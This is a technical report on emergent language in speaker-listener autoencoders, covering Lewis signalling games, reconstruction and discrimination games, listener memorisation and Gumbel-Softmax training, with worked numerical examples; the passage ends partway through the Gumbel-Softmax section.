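# Emergent language in speaker-listener autoencoders: discrete messages, Gumbel-Softmax training and compositional structure

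## What a speaker-listener autoencoder is

A speaker-listener autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learn to communicate with each other. The speaker turns an input, such as a picture, into a short string of symbols. The listener receives only that string and tries to reconstruct the input. Researchers train the two networks together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. The symbols have no preset meanings, so any meaning they acquire comes from training. The field that studies these systems is called emergent communication or emergent language. Its papers usually call the speaker the sender or encoder, and the listener the receiver or decoder.

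In this report, a neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures an error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The speaker-listener set-up is older than the networks now used in it.

### Lewis's signalling game

The task goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis wanted to explain how words could have their meanings by convention when the first speakers had no language in which to agree on anything. Part of his answer was a two-player game. The world is in one of several states. One player sees the state and sends a signal. The other sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players win or lose together.

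Lepore and Stone work through the standard illustration, Paul Revere's ride, in *David Lewis on Convention*. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British are coming by land or by sea, and Revere has to place the defences. The sexton can hang one lantern for land and two for sea, or the reverse, and Revere can read the lanterns either way. If their plans match, each gets a payoff of 1, and otherwise each gets 0. The two possible conventions are equally good, and nothing about lanterns favours either one. Lewis's general account treats a convention the same way, as "an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) puts it. A convention perpetuates itself because nobody gains by departing from it alone.

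The game also has bad equilibria. If the sexton hangs one lantern whatever the British do, Revere has no reason to look at the church, and if Revere doesn't look, the sexton has no reason to change his signal. Two learners can get stuck in this state without any signal ever meaning anything.

Lewis was describing people, who hold expectations about one another and know that the others hold them too. A pair of networks has no such expectations, so it does not have a convention in Lewis's full sense. The game also applies to networks, though, and its solutions are still arbitrary. *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Pietquin and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to model how a shared code arises, which is to let the two players learn and shape their signals over many rounds of trial and error.

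### From two players to two networks

In a speaker-listener autoencoder, the speaker network takes the sexton's role and the listener network takes Revere's. The state is an image, and a message replaces the lanterns. The message is a sequence of up to *L* symbols, each drawn from a finite vocabulary *V*. The symbols have no built-in meaning.

The type of game depends on what the listener does with the message. In a *reconstruction game*, the listener must rebuild the speaker's input. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (Elberg, del Rio et al., 2025) does this with pictures of coloured solids in a room and measures the error pixel by pixel. Many experiments instead use attribute-value inputs, which are lists of attributes such as "colour: red, shape: square". *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*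 (2025) is a recent example.

In a *discrimination game*, or referential game, the listener sees several candidates and must pick the one the speaker's message refers to. An early neural version appears in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016). Both networks saw the same two photographs, but only the speaker knew which was the target, and it could send a single symbol. Both received a reward of 1 if the listener chose correctly and 0 otherwise. *CtD* (2026) concentrates on variants in which several candidates can be targets at once.

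A message needs to carry less information for discrimination than for reconstruction. If the candidates are a red circle and a green square, the listener can pick the right one from a message about colour alone. Networks can also win with cruder shortcuts. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe a 2018 replication of the two-photograph game in which networks trained on real pictures communicated almost as well about blobs of random noise. The symbols evidently never meant "dog" or "car", and more likely carried some comparison of surface features between the two images. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, chose reconstruction partly because the code that arises in a discrimination game depends on how many wrong candidates there are and how the experimenter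 picks them.

In the reconstruction game, the speaker and listener together form an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, show this correspondence for a probabilistic kind of autoencoder, with the speaker as the encoder, the listener as the decoder, and the message as the code in the middle. The code in an ordinary autoencoder is a list of real numbers, whereas a speaker-listener autoencoder has a *discrete bottleneck*, meaning that everything the listener learns about the input must pass through a message of discrete symbols.

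In principle, a single real number, read precisely enough, could label every picture in a collection, whereas a symbol from a vocabulary of three can take only three values. Discrete symbols also make training harder. A symbol can't change by a small amount, so the listener's error doesn't directly show which way to adjust the speaker's weights. Researchers work around this with methods such as Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation to drawing a symbol, or with methods that reward whole messages according to how well they worked.

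Whether a speaker-listener autoencoder is two communicating agents or one network with an unusual middle layer is partly a matter of taste. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a continuous channel effectively turns both networks into a single large one, and they hold that the discrete bottleneck makes the simulation truly "multi-agent". Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, set a stricter standard. They object that Gumbel-Softmax lets the listener's exact error flow back to the speaker, so the two learn "as if they were mentally connected", which is unrealistic as a model of two people. This objection matters much more for studying human language than for learning a good discrete code.

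### Nine objects and two codes

In a simple example, the world has nine objects, each with one of three colours and one of three shapes. Each message has two symbols from the vocabulary *a*, *b* and *c*, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible messages, one for each object.

Here is one code the speaker might use:

| | circle | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | aa | ab | ac |
| **green** | ba | bb | bc |
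| **blue** | ca | cb | cc |

The first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The symbol *c* means blue in first place and triangle in second, so its meaning depends on its position. This is a *compositional code*, in which separate parts of the message stand for separate attributes and can be combined freely.

Here is another:

| | circle | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | cb | aa | bc |
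| **green** | ac | cc | ba |
| **blue** | bb | ca | ab |

This is a *holistic code*, in which each message is an arbitrary label for a whole object, so no single symbol stands for "blue" or "circle".

Both codes are lossless. Each object has its own message, so a listener that knows the code can rebuild all nine without error. Elberg and colleagues call a code degenerate if it gives several objects the same message, in which case the listener has to guess. If only training error counts, the two codes are equally good.

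The task does little to favour compositional codes. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to pair nine objects with nine messages. Building a compositional code involves choosing which position carries colour (2 ways), assigning the three symbols to the colours (6 ways) and assigning them to the shapes (6 ways), which makes 72 codes. So one lossless code in 5,040 is compositional. Networks do not choose codes at random, and the way they learn may favour some codes over others. But any such preference has to come from the learners or from some added pressure, because every lossless code allows a perfect score.

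The codes give different results when an object is missing from training. Suppose the networks train on eight objects, including blue squares and triangles and red and green circles, but never see a blue circle. The blue circle is then a *held-out combination*, a test input whose attribute values all occurred in training but never together. Chaabouni and colleagues explain their test with the same example, and Elberg and colleagues split their pictures on the same principle.

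With the compositional code, a speaker that has learned the rule sends *ca*. The listener has seen *c* in first place for the other two blue objects and *a* in second place for the other two circles, so together the symbols indicate a blue circle.

The holistic code has no rule to learn. The table assigns *bb* to the blue circle, but training on the eight objects would never have fixed that entry, and the speaker might just as well send a message that already belongs to another object. Even if it did send *bb*, the best guess of a listener that tried to read the parts would be a blue triangle, because an initial *b* has only ever meant a triangle and a final *b* has gone with the red circle and the blue triangle. Rita and colleagues, in their 2024 chapter, class this outcome as overfitting because the networks have a working label for every training object but nothing that extends to new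 ones.

The first of two complications is that a compositional code does not guarantee a listener that reads it compositionally. A listener could memorise the eight training messages as unrelated labels, make no errors on them, and still be unable to interpret the unseen message *ca*. This problem arises even in simpler, non-neural versions of Lewis's game. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) argues that listeners in the usual models treat messages as wholes even when speakers compose them from parts, and it builds more sophisticated listeners that use the parts.

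A code can also follow a rule without being compositional. Suppose the three colours are numbered 0, 1, 2, and so are the three shapes. The first symbol could encode the colour number plus the shape number, and the second the colour number minus the shape number, both modulo 3. All nine messages would still differ. Neither symbol encodes colour or shape alone, yet a listener that had learned the arithmetic could reconstruct a blue circle it had never seen. So success on held-out combinations does not prove that a code is compositional.

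### Where the idea comes from and what it is for

Simulations of invented languages began well before deep learning. In 1998 John Batali had one network encode the meaning of simple phrases such as "you smile" as strings of characters for another to decode, and the strings came to mirror the grammatical structure of the phrases. Luc Steels's "Talking Heads" robots also developed a language, which *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) describes as "bearing little resemblance to natural language". Simon Kirby's 2001 simulations passed a random language down a chain of teachers and students, a procedure called iterated learning, until its words had parts. *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of *qu* for "red square", where *q* goes with the colour and *u* tends to go with the shape. Modern networks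 were used in the referential games of 2016, but the speakers could send only one symbol. Havrylov and Titov extended the messages to strings in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017). Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues reviewed 181 publications in their survey of the field, *Emergent Language* (2024).

People build these systems for different reasons. Some want to know how human language began. No record survives of its intermediate stages, and experiments with human volunteers cannot cover large populations or evolutionary timescales, so simulation fills part of the gap. Others want a better internal code for machines. A person can list and count messages made of discrete symbols and compare them with words, which is hard to do with vectors of real numbers. These messages may still be hard to interpret, since Lazaridou and Baroni warn that networks often succeed at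 the task with very opaque codes. Still others want machines that can coordinate with one another and eventually with people.

Compositional structure matters to all of these aims. It is a hallmark of human language, it would make the messages easier to read, and it could make it possible to understand messages about combinations that nobody has described before. But does it arise when two networks learn to communicate? And where it does, do the networks handle held-out combinations better because of it? Some early papers counted a code as compositional whenever it coped with unseen combinations, a practice that Chaabouni and colleagues criticised in 2020. That definition assumes the answer to the second question, so testing whether structure helps requires measuring the structure of the messages separately from the listener's success.

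## From image to message and back: the networks and the training objective

### One picture through the system

Elberg and colleagues built a typical recent system in 2025. Their pictures of solids in a room come from Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated scenes. The scenes vary in six properties, which allow 480,000 combinations: the hues of the floor, the wall and the object, and the object's shape, size and orientation.

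A picture first goes into an image encoder, made of four convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters all over the picture) and a linear layer. The encoder is half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which describes each picture by a range of values for each of several hidden quantities and learns to redraw the picture from values within those ranges. This VAE has 128 hidden quantities, so the encoder reduces the picture to 128 means and 128 spreads. Elberg and colleagues trained the VAE beforehand, for 15 passes through the data, and then kept its weights fixed while the speaker and listener learned.

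The speaker is an LSTM, a network that works through a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next as a memory. The speaker has a hidden state of 256 numbers and starts from the encoder's description of the picture. At each of ten steps, it scores each of 15 symbols, converts the scores to probabilities and draws the next symbol of the message. There are 15¹⁰ (about 577 billion) possible messages, more than a million for every scene in Shapes3D.

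The listener, another LSTM of the same size, reads the ten symbols in order. It turns its final hidden state into a list of numbers like the one the encoder produces. The frozen VAE's image decoder then generates an image from that list. The training error is the mean squared difference between the pixels of this image and those of the original.

To reduce the error, the training program works backwards from the output image. It calculates how each pixel should change, then how the decoder's input should change to produce that, and then how to adjust the listener's weights. Gumbel-Softmax lets it continue the calculation through the discrete message to the speaker. The encoder and decoder stay fixed, so training changes only the two LSTMs and the small layers attached to them.

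Freezing the visual parts is mostly for convenience. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, used a similar two-stage procedure because training through discrete messages is much slower and less stable than ordinary training. Their image networks took under ten minutes to train, while the communication game took about four hours on one of their two datasets.

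Freezing the visual networks also has drawbacks. The speaker can only describe what the encoder has kept, and the listener can only produce pictures that the decoder can draw. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that experiments with a fixed visual network can show how the messages relate to the input, but not how communicating changes the way the networks process images. Elberg and colleagues add that freezing may bias their comparison with ordinary autoencoders, whose encoders keep learning.

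### Drawing the symbols

An LSTM speaker chooses its symbols in order, and each choice can depend on the earlier ones. In symbols, the probability of a message *m* for an image *x* is

P(m|x) = P(m₁|x) × P(m₂|x, m₁) × P(m₃|x, m₁, m₂) × …

A simpler speaker produces the whole message at once. It has a separate output layer, or head, for each position, and each head chooses its symbol from the image alone:

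P(m|x) = P(m₁|x) × P(m₂|x) × P(m₃|x) × …

The parallel speaker is faster, because it needs one step instead of ten, but it can mix symbols from different messages when several are likely for the same object. Suppose that, early in training, a speaker with two-symbol messages gives equal weight to *ca* and *bb* as names for the blue circle. A recurrent speaker can send each of them half the time, because its second symbol can depend on its first. A parallel speaker draws *c* or *b* for the first position and, independently, *a* or *b* for the second. Half of its messages are therefore *cb* or *ba*, which were not candidate names for the blue circle and may already name other objects.

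Once a speaker always sends the same message for a given image, this difference disappears, because every symbol is then a function of the image and large enough heads can compute any such function. Separate heads also don't guarantee a compositional code, since two heads could learn the sum-and-difference code from the previous section, in which neither symbol stands for colour or shape alone.

Speakers usually draw symbols at random during training but not afterwards. Random draws let the speaker try messages that it currently scores lower, and the listener's error shows whether those messages work better. At test time, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021), take the symbol with the highest score, so a given image always gets the same symbol.

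For a recurrent speaker, taking the most probable symbol at each step doesn't always give the most probable message. Suppose the first symbol is *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, the most likely second symbol is another *a*, with probability 0.4. After *b*, it is another *b*, with probability 0.9. Choosing step by step gives *aa*, with probability 0.24, although *bb* has probability 0.36. A parallel speaker can't have this problem, because its positions are independent.

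The listener's input also differs between training and testing. Elberg and colleagues use Gumbel-Softmax without the straight-through method, which would send a single discrete symbol forward, so during training their listener receives a weighted blend of symbols at each position. The blend may carry more information than a single symbol could, so a low training error does not by itself show that the discrete code works.

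### Splitting the loss in two

Training can fail because the speaker sends the same message for different images or because the listener misreads distinct messages. Rita and colleagues (2022) showed that the reconstruction loss is exactly the sum of two terms, one for each failure.

The listener outputs probabilities instead of a picture. Let p(x) be the probability that input *x* comes up, and q(x|m) the probability the listener gives to *x* after reading message *m*. The loss is the average of −log q(x|m) over inputs drawn from p(x) and the messages the speaker sends for them. It is low when the listener gives the correct input a high probability.

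Someone who knew exactly how the speaker behaves could work out the correct probability of each input from the message, using Bayes' rule:

p(x|m) = p(x) P(m|x) / Σ p(x′) P(m|x′)

where the sum runs over all inputs x′. The listener's loss on one input can then be written as

−log q(x|m) = −log p(x|m) + log [ p(x|m) / q(x|m) ]

because the two p(x|m) terms cancel. Now take the average. The average of −log p(x|m) is the conditional entropy H(X|M), which measures how uncertain the input remains once the message is known. The average of the other term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are the same. The result is

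average loss = H(X|M) + average over messages of KL( p(x|m) ‖ q(x|m) )

Rita and colleagues call H(X|M) the *information loss*. It depends only on the speaker and is zero when every message refers to a single input. They call the KL term the *co-adaptation loss*. It measures how far the listener is from the best possible listener for that speaker.

The nine coloured shapes from the previous section show how either information loss or co-adaptation loss can make up the whole loss. If all nine are equally likely, the uncertainty before any message is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. If the speaker encodes only the colour, three shapes share each message, and the information loss is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. A listener that gives each of the three shapes a probability of one third has zero co-adaptation loss, and no listener could do better with this code. A listener that favours circles, with probabilities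 of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, has a total loss of about 1.67 bits, of which about 0.08 is co-adaptation loss. If instead the speaker has a lossless code but the listener has learned nothing and gives every object a probability of one ninth, the information loss is zero and all 3.17 bits are co-adaptation loss.

Only the co-adaptation loss changes the listener's weights, because the listener can't make the speaker's messages any less ambiguous. The speaker receives gradients from both parts of the loss. If the listener were always perfectly adapted to the speaker's current code, the speaker would only need to avoid ambiguity, and any lossless code would do. The co-adaptation loss can favor some lossless codes over others because it is lower for messages that are easier for the listener to read.

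### Listeners that memorise

Networks usually train on a small part of the inputs they will have to describe. Each part of the loss can then be low on the training inputs and high on new ones. The speaker might give each training input a distinct message but use the same message for several new inputs, or the listener might read the training messages correctly but misread new ones.

Rita and colleagues trained speakers and listeners on lists of six attributes, each with ten possible values. Of the million possible objects, they used 4,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Messages had up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten, which allowed more than enough messages for every object to have its own. They trained the speaker by policy gradient, a reward-based family of methods that includes REINFORCE, and the listener by ordinary gradient descent. All runs with the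 standard setup got more than 99% of the training objects right.

Rita and colleagues estimated the two losses, because calculating them exactly would mean summing over all million objects. They froze the speaker and trained a new listener, the *probe*, on the speaker's messages until the probe stopped improving. The probe's loss is an estimate of the information loss, and subtracting it from the original listener's loss gives the co-adaptation loss.

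The information loss fell quickly to almost zero on both training and test objects, so the speaker produced distinct messages even for objects it had never seen. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on the test objects, which means the listener was memorising.

When the researchers removed the co-adaptation loss from the speaker's objective, so that the speaker no longer adjusted to such a listener, accuracy on new objects was 15 percentage points lower than under ordinary training. Adjusting to a listener helps the speaker find a better code, so they changed the listener instead.

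In the standard set-up, the listener trains continuously alongside the speaker. Rita and colleagues compared this with resetting the listener to random weights after every speaker update and retraining it, either for a fixed number of steps or until its validation error stopped improving. With fewer than about 50 steps, the listener learned too little for either network to succeed. Between about 50 and 250, accuracy was high on both training objects and new ones. Beyond 250, accuracy on new objects collapsed. The researchers also tried common ways of discouraging memorisation in a continuously trained listener: dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training), weight decay (keeping weights small) and removing layer normalisation (which rescales a network's internal signals).

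| Listener during training | Accuracy on new objects | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Continuous, dropout | 0.64 | 0.24 | 4.86 |
| Continuous, weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| Continuous, weight decay, no layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Reset, stopped by validation error | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Reset, best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

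Accuracy is the average share of attributes recovered correctly, and topographic similarity measures the degree to which similar objects get similar messages. To measure accuracy, the researchers trained a fresh listener on each speaker's messages and stopped before it could memorise them. The 37-point gain in accuracy therefore comes from a difference between the codes, not from the original listener decoding them poorly. A listener that has memorised its training messages can probably decode irregular messages as easily as regular ones, so training puts no pressure on the speaker to make its messages regular. Weight decay on the speaker alone raised accuracy only from 0.58 to 0.62, which also suggests that the listener is the main cause of the irregularity.

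Resetting the listener after every speaker update takes a lot of computation, but the benefit extends beyond lists of attributes. Rita and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs, in a discrimination game with 1,000 candidates. The two kinds of listener were almost equally accurate with the full training sets. With only 1% of the training data, stopping the listener early raised accuracy from 0.39 to 0.69 on photographs of faces and from 0.51 to 0.64 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Topographic similarity stayed about the same, however, so either the better codes for photographs are not more structured or this score does not capture their structure. There is therefore much broader evidence that overfitting harms performance than that reducing it produces structure.

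Elberg and colleagues keep the same listener throughout training and stop the whole run when the validation error levels off. This limits memorisation to some extent, but it differs from stopping the listener between speaker updates, and the 2022 result suggests that the difference could matter.

### What the two games reward

The split also applies to discrimination games, where the information loss is the uncertainty about which candidate is the target, given both the message and the candidates. A message can convey very little about an image and still have no information loss, as long as it fits no other candidate.

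Ben Zion and colleagues worked out how this difference affects the meaning of messages. They call a code *semantically consistent* if two inputs that share a message are, on average, closer together than two inputs picked at random, as measured by the squared distance between their vectors. Equivalently, the average variance of the inputs within each message is lower than the variance of all the inputs together.

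In a reconstruction game with squared error, the best answer to a message is the average of all the inputs that the speaker describes with it. The loss therefore splits much as it did before:

average squared error = average variance within a message + average squared distance between the listener's answer and the best answer

With an ideal listener, the loss reduces to the variance among inputs that share a message, so the speaker's task is to group similar inputs. This is also the objective of k-means clustering, a standard method for dividing data into groups around their averages. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that every optimal code under this objective is semantically consistent, provided the listener can compute any function and the speaker can produce at least one consistent code.

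Discrimination gives no such guarantee. When the experimenter picks the wrong candidates at random, an ideal listener rules out every candidate that the speaker would have described differently and guesses among the rest. The listener's accuracy depends only on how often a wrong candidate happens to share the target's message. With one wrong candidate, the speaker's objective is to minimise the sum of the squared message frequencies, which means using all messages equally often, regardless of which inputs share a message.

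Their counterexample has twelve inputs, the numbers 1 to 6 and −1 to −6, and six messages. The speaker uses one message for 1 and −1, another for 2 and −2, and so on. In the discrimination game with one wrong candidate, that candidate shares the target's message one time in six, and the listener then has to guess. The listener wins 11 times out of 12 overall, and no code can do better. In a reconstruction game, the average of each pair is 0, so the listener's best answer is always 0. The average squared error is about 15.2, the same as with no message. Pairing neighbours instead, such as 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, would reduce the error to 0.25 without changing the discrimination score.

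The theorem about reconstruction constrains a code only when several inputs have to share a message. A lossless code is automatically consistent, because it never gives two different inputs the same message. Both codes for the nine shapes are therefore consistent, including the holistic one. In the system of Elberg and colleagues, which has more than a million messages for every scene, a lossless code could be entirely arbitrary and still count as consistent.

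Ben Zion and colleagues trained both kinds of system on two sets of images and found that different images often shared a message. Shapes has pictures of one coloured shape at a random position, size and angle, and MNIST has handwritten digits. Each message had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. For comparison, the researchers shuffled which images got which message in each trained code, keeping the number of images per message the same.

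| Images and game | Distinct messages | Accuracy with 41 candidates | Variance within messages | Same, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 307 | 31.6% | 1,334 | 2,555 |
| Shapes, discrimination | 252 | 62.0% | 2,280 | 2,794 |
| MNIST, reconstruction | 2,524 | 88.0% | 372 | 1,030 |
| MNIST, discrimination | 402 | 78.8% | 1,226 | 1,785 |

To compare the games on accuracy, the researchers had the reconstruction systems choose the candidate closest to the rebuilt picture. On Shapes, reconstruction training cut the variance within messages by almost half compared with shuffling, and discrimination training cut it by about a fifth. On MNIST, the cuts were 64% and 31% respectively. The theorem shows that the discrimination objective doesn't require messages to group similar images, but training still produced some grouping, presumably because it is easier for networks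 to treat similar images similarly.

The discrimination speakers used fewer distinct messages than the reconstruction speakers, contrary to the prediction that an ideal speaker in a discrimination game would spread its inputs evenly over all the messages. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy.

Ben Zion and colleagues also define a stricter property, under which inputs with *nearby* messages must be similar too. They prove that reconstruction leads to this property if the listener's errors are small enough and its output changes only slightly when the message changes slightly. Their measurements of the property were inconclusive.

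### Communicating about noise

Networks can score well in a discrimination game while using a very strange code. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, replicated the two-photograph game and found that the networks could also communicate about noise. A frozen image network turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers, and the speaker sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 100. The speaker and listener saw the same two photographs in one version of the game, and different photographs of the same two kinds of thing in the other, so that a speaker describing one beaver had a listener looking at another.

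After training, the researchers replaced the photographs' 4,096 numbers with random ones drawn from a normal distribution. Networks trained on identical photographs scored 95% on this noise, where guessing would give 50%. Networks trained on different photographs scored 87% on it, more than the 83% they scored on their own task with new photographs.

When the speaker and listener saw the same photographs, they came to represent images almost identically. Their patterns of similarity had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with those in the image network's output. The speaker represented two pictures of avocados as dissimilar, although the image network treated them as alike, and it represented a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical. With pairs of noise inputs, swapping the target changed the speaker's preferred symbol more than 99% of the time, as it would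 if the symbol expressed a comparison of the two inputs.

Training both networks from scratch, instead of using a frozen image network, did not solve the problem. Dessì and colleagues tried this with 1.3 million photographs of 1,000 categories. The speaker sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the listener had to find the target among 128 photographs, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. Without any other change, the networks were right on 91.2% of new photographs. But they were also right on 43.4% of pictures made of random pixels, and on 84.7% of them when the speaker and listener shared one image network.

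Data augmentation stopped the networks from succeeding by comparing fine details such as the brightness of particular pixels. The researchers randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred the pictures, so the speaker and listener saw different versions of the same photograph. Accuracy on new photographs fell to about 82%, but accuracy on noise fell to 0.8%, the level of guessing. The symbols also matched the photographs' categories better, and some covered recognisable kinds of picture, such as birds on branches or objects that glow in the dark. The networks also learned useful visual features. A simple classifier built on the speaker's image network recognised about 60% of photographs correctly, compared with less than 5% without augmentation.

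Agents that fail to communicate about noise don't necessarily have a meaningful code, so Dessì and colleagues checked the categories separately. However, a code that works equally well on random numbers can't depend on what the pictures show. The different-photograph game of 2018 was meant to have the same effect as augmentation, but it didn't. It may have been too easy, since agents can use many more shortcuts with two candidates than with 128.

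### What a pixel error rewards

In a reconstruction game the listener has no candidates to compare, so it can't rely on relative shortcuts like these. It has to produce the whole picture, and the error includes every pixel. A nearly correct colour adds less error than a badly wrong one, whereas an all-or-nothing score is the same for every wrong answer. Ben Zion and colleagues consider this graded error the main advantage of a reconstruction objective.

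The pixel error weights each property by how many pixels it affects and how strongly. In Shapes3D, the wall and the floor fill much of the picture, while changing a cube to a cylinder of the same colour affects only the pixels where their outlines and shading differ. If the wall covers 1,600 pixels, the change of shape affects 100, and the errors per pixel are equally large, the wrong wall colour adds sixteen times as much error as the wrong shape. A speaker that can't yet encode everything will therefore probably learn the colours of large areas first, and small details late or never. A loss based on lists of attributes, as in the experiments of Rita and colleagues, gives each attribute the same weight.

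Pixel error can also be lower for a vague reconstruction than for a sharp one with the ball in the wrong place. Take a white ball of 100 pixels on a black background, with white as 1 and black as 0. A reconstruction without the ball has a total squared error of 100. A perfect ball drawn one ball's width too far to the left has an error of 200, because the missing ball and the misplaced one both count. If the message leaves two separate positions equally likely, the best reconstruction shows two half-bright balls, with an error of 50. No scene in the data looks like that, but the average of the possible images always minimises the expected squared error. Blurred reconstructions therefore often indicate that the message doesn't specify some detail of the scene.

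This limits what we can learn about pictures from semantic consistency. The definition relies on distance, and Ben Zion and colleagues assume that closer inputs are more alike in meaning. They note that for images it may be better to measure distance between the outputs of a pretrained network than between raw pixels. Two copies of the same handwritten 7, one shifted a few pixels sideways, can be further apart in pixel distance than a 7 and a 1. A code that groups images by pixel distance can therefore be semantically consistent and still put the two 7s in different groups.

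Elberg and colleagues also doubt that squared pixel error is the right choice, especially for natural photographs. They suggest perceptual losses, which compare pictures using the features of a trained image network, and adversarial losses, in which another network learns to tell reconstructions from real pictures. They also suggest contrastive losses, which reward a reconstruction for being closer to its own original than to other pictures. Any of these would change which details the speaker is rewarded for describing. A contrastive loss would also bring back some features of a discrimination game, including dependence on the choice of comparison pictures.

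## Gumbel-Softmax: drawing a symbol and passing a gradient through it

### Why a drawn symbol blocks the gradient

Training the speaker requires backpropagation through the message. Backpropagation finds how much each step's output would change if its input moved by a tiny amount, and multiplies these slopes together. Drawing a symbol has zero slope, so the whole product is zero.

Suppose a speaker with the vocabulary *a*, *b* and *c* gives the symbols probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for some picture, and the program draws *b*. If a small change to the speaker's weights raises the probability of *b* from 0.300 to 0.301, the message is still *b*, the listener rebuilds the same picture, and the loss does not change, so its slope is zero. A larger change may switch the draw to another symbol, but the loss jumps at that point and has no usable slope there either.

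The average loss over many draws changes smoothly with the probabilities. If f(a) is the loss when the listener reads *a*, the average is 0.5 f(a) + 0.3 f(b) + 0.2 f(c). Computing its exact gradient requires running the listener once for every possible message. Wang and Bui (2026) point out in *Beyond ReinMax* that this is impractical when f is a large neural network. It is also impractical for long messages. The system of Elberg and colleagues would need about 577 billion runs of the listener for each picture. Practical methods therefore estimate the gradient from a single draw.

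### The Gumbel-max trick

The Gumbel-max trick rewrites the draw so that all the randomness comes from outside the network. For each symbol *i*, the program picks a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and turns it into noise:

gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

It adds the noise to the symbol's log-probability and sends the symbol with the largest total:

symbol = the *i* with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ

Noise of this shape follows the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to describe extreme values. It ensures that each symbol is drawn with exactly its own probability.

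The proof treats the draw as a race. Let wᵢ = −log uᵢ. The chance that wᵢ is greater than *t* is the chance that uᵢ is less than exp(−t), which is exp(−t), so wᵢ behaves like the waiting time for a random event. Since gᵢ = −log wᵢ, the total for symbol *i* is

log pᵢ − log wᵢ = −log(wᵢ / pᵢ)

The largest total therefore belongs to the symbol with the smallest wᵢ / pᵢ, the one that finishes first. The chance that symbol *i* is still running at time *t* is exp(−pᵢt). Symbol *k* wins at time *t* if it finishes then, which has density pₖ exp(−pₖt), while all the others are still running. Multiplying these terms gives pₖ exp(−t), because the probabilities add up to 1. Summing over all times gives

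∫ pₖ exp(−t) dt = pₖ

with *t* running from zero to infinity, and this is the probability the speaker assigned.

In the example, suppose the random numbers are about 0.33, 0.67 and 0.44, which give noise of −0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. Adding the noise to the log-probabilities of −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61 gives totals of −0.79 for *a*, −0.30 for *b* and −1.41 for *c*. The program sends *b*, although *a* was more probable. Over many draws, it would send *a* half the time.

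Once the program has drawn the noise, it computes the symbol from the speaker's scores by ordinary arithmetic. Variational autoencoders use the same idea when they scale and shift standard noise to draw from a normal distribution. The normal draw is then smooth in its parameters, but the Gumbel-max draw still picks the largest total. With the noise above, the total for *a* would have to rise by 0.49 before *a* replaced *b*, and any smaller change would leave the symbol the same.

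### Softening the choice

Two groups found the same remedy independently in 2016 and published it at the same conference in 2017. Both kept the noise and replaced the hard choice with a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) gave the method its usual name. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) introduced the other name, formed from "continuous" and "discrete". As the temperature τ rises, the shares approach equality, and as it falls towards zero, the largest share approaches 1.

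The table gives the relaxed sample for the draw above. The last column is the slope of *b*'s share, y, with respect to *b*'s score, which equals y(1 − y)/τ.

| Temperature | Share of *a* | Share of *b* | Share of *c* | Slope for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | practically 0 |

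The symbol *b* has the largest share at every temperature, because dividing all the totals by the same number doesn't change their order. Maddison and colleagues prove that, at any temperature, rounding a relaxed sample to its largest entry therefore selects each symbol with exactly the probability the speaker assigned it.

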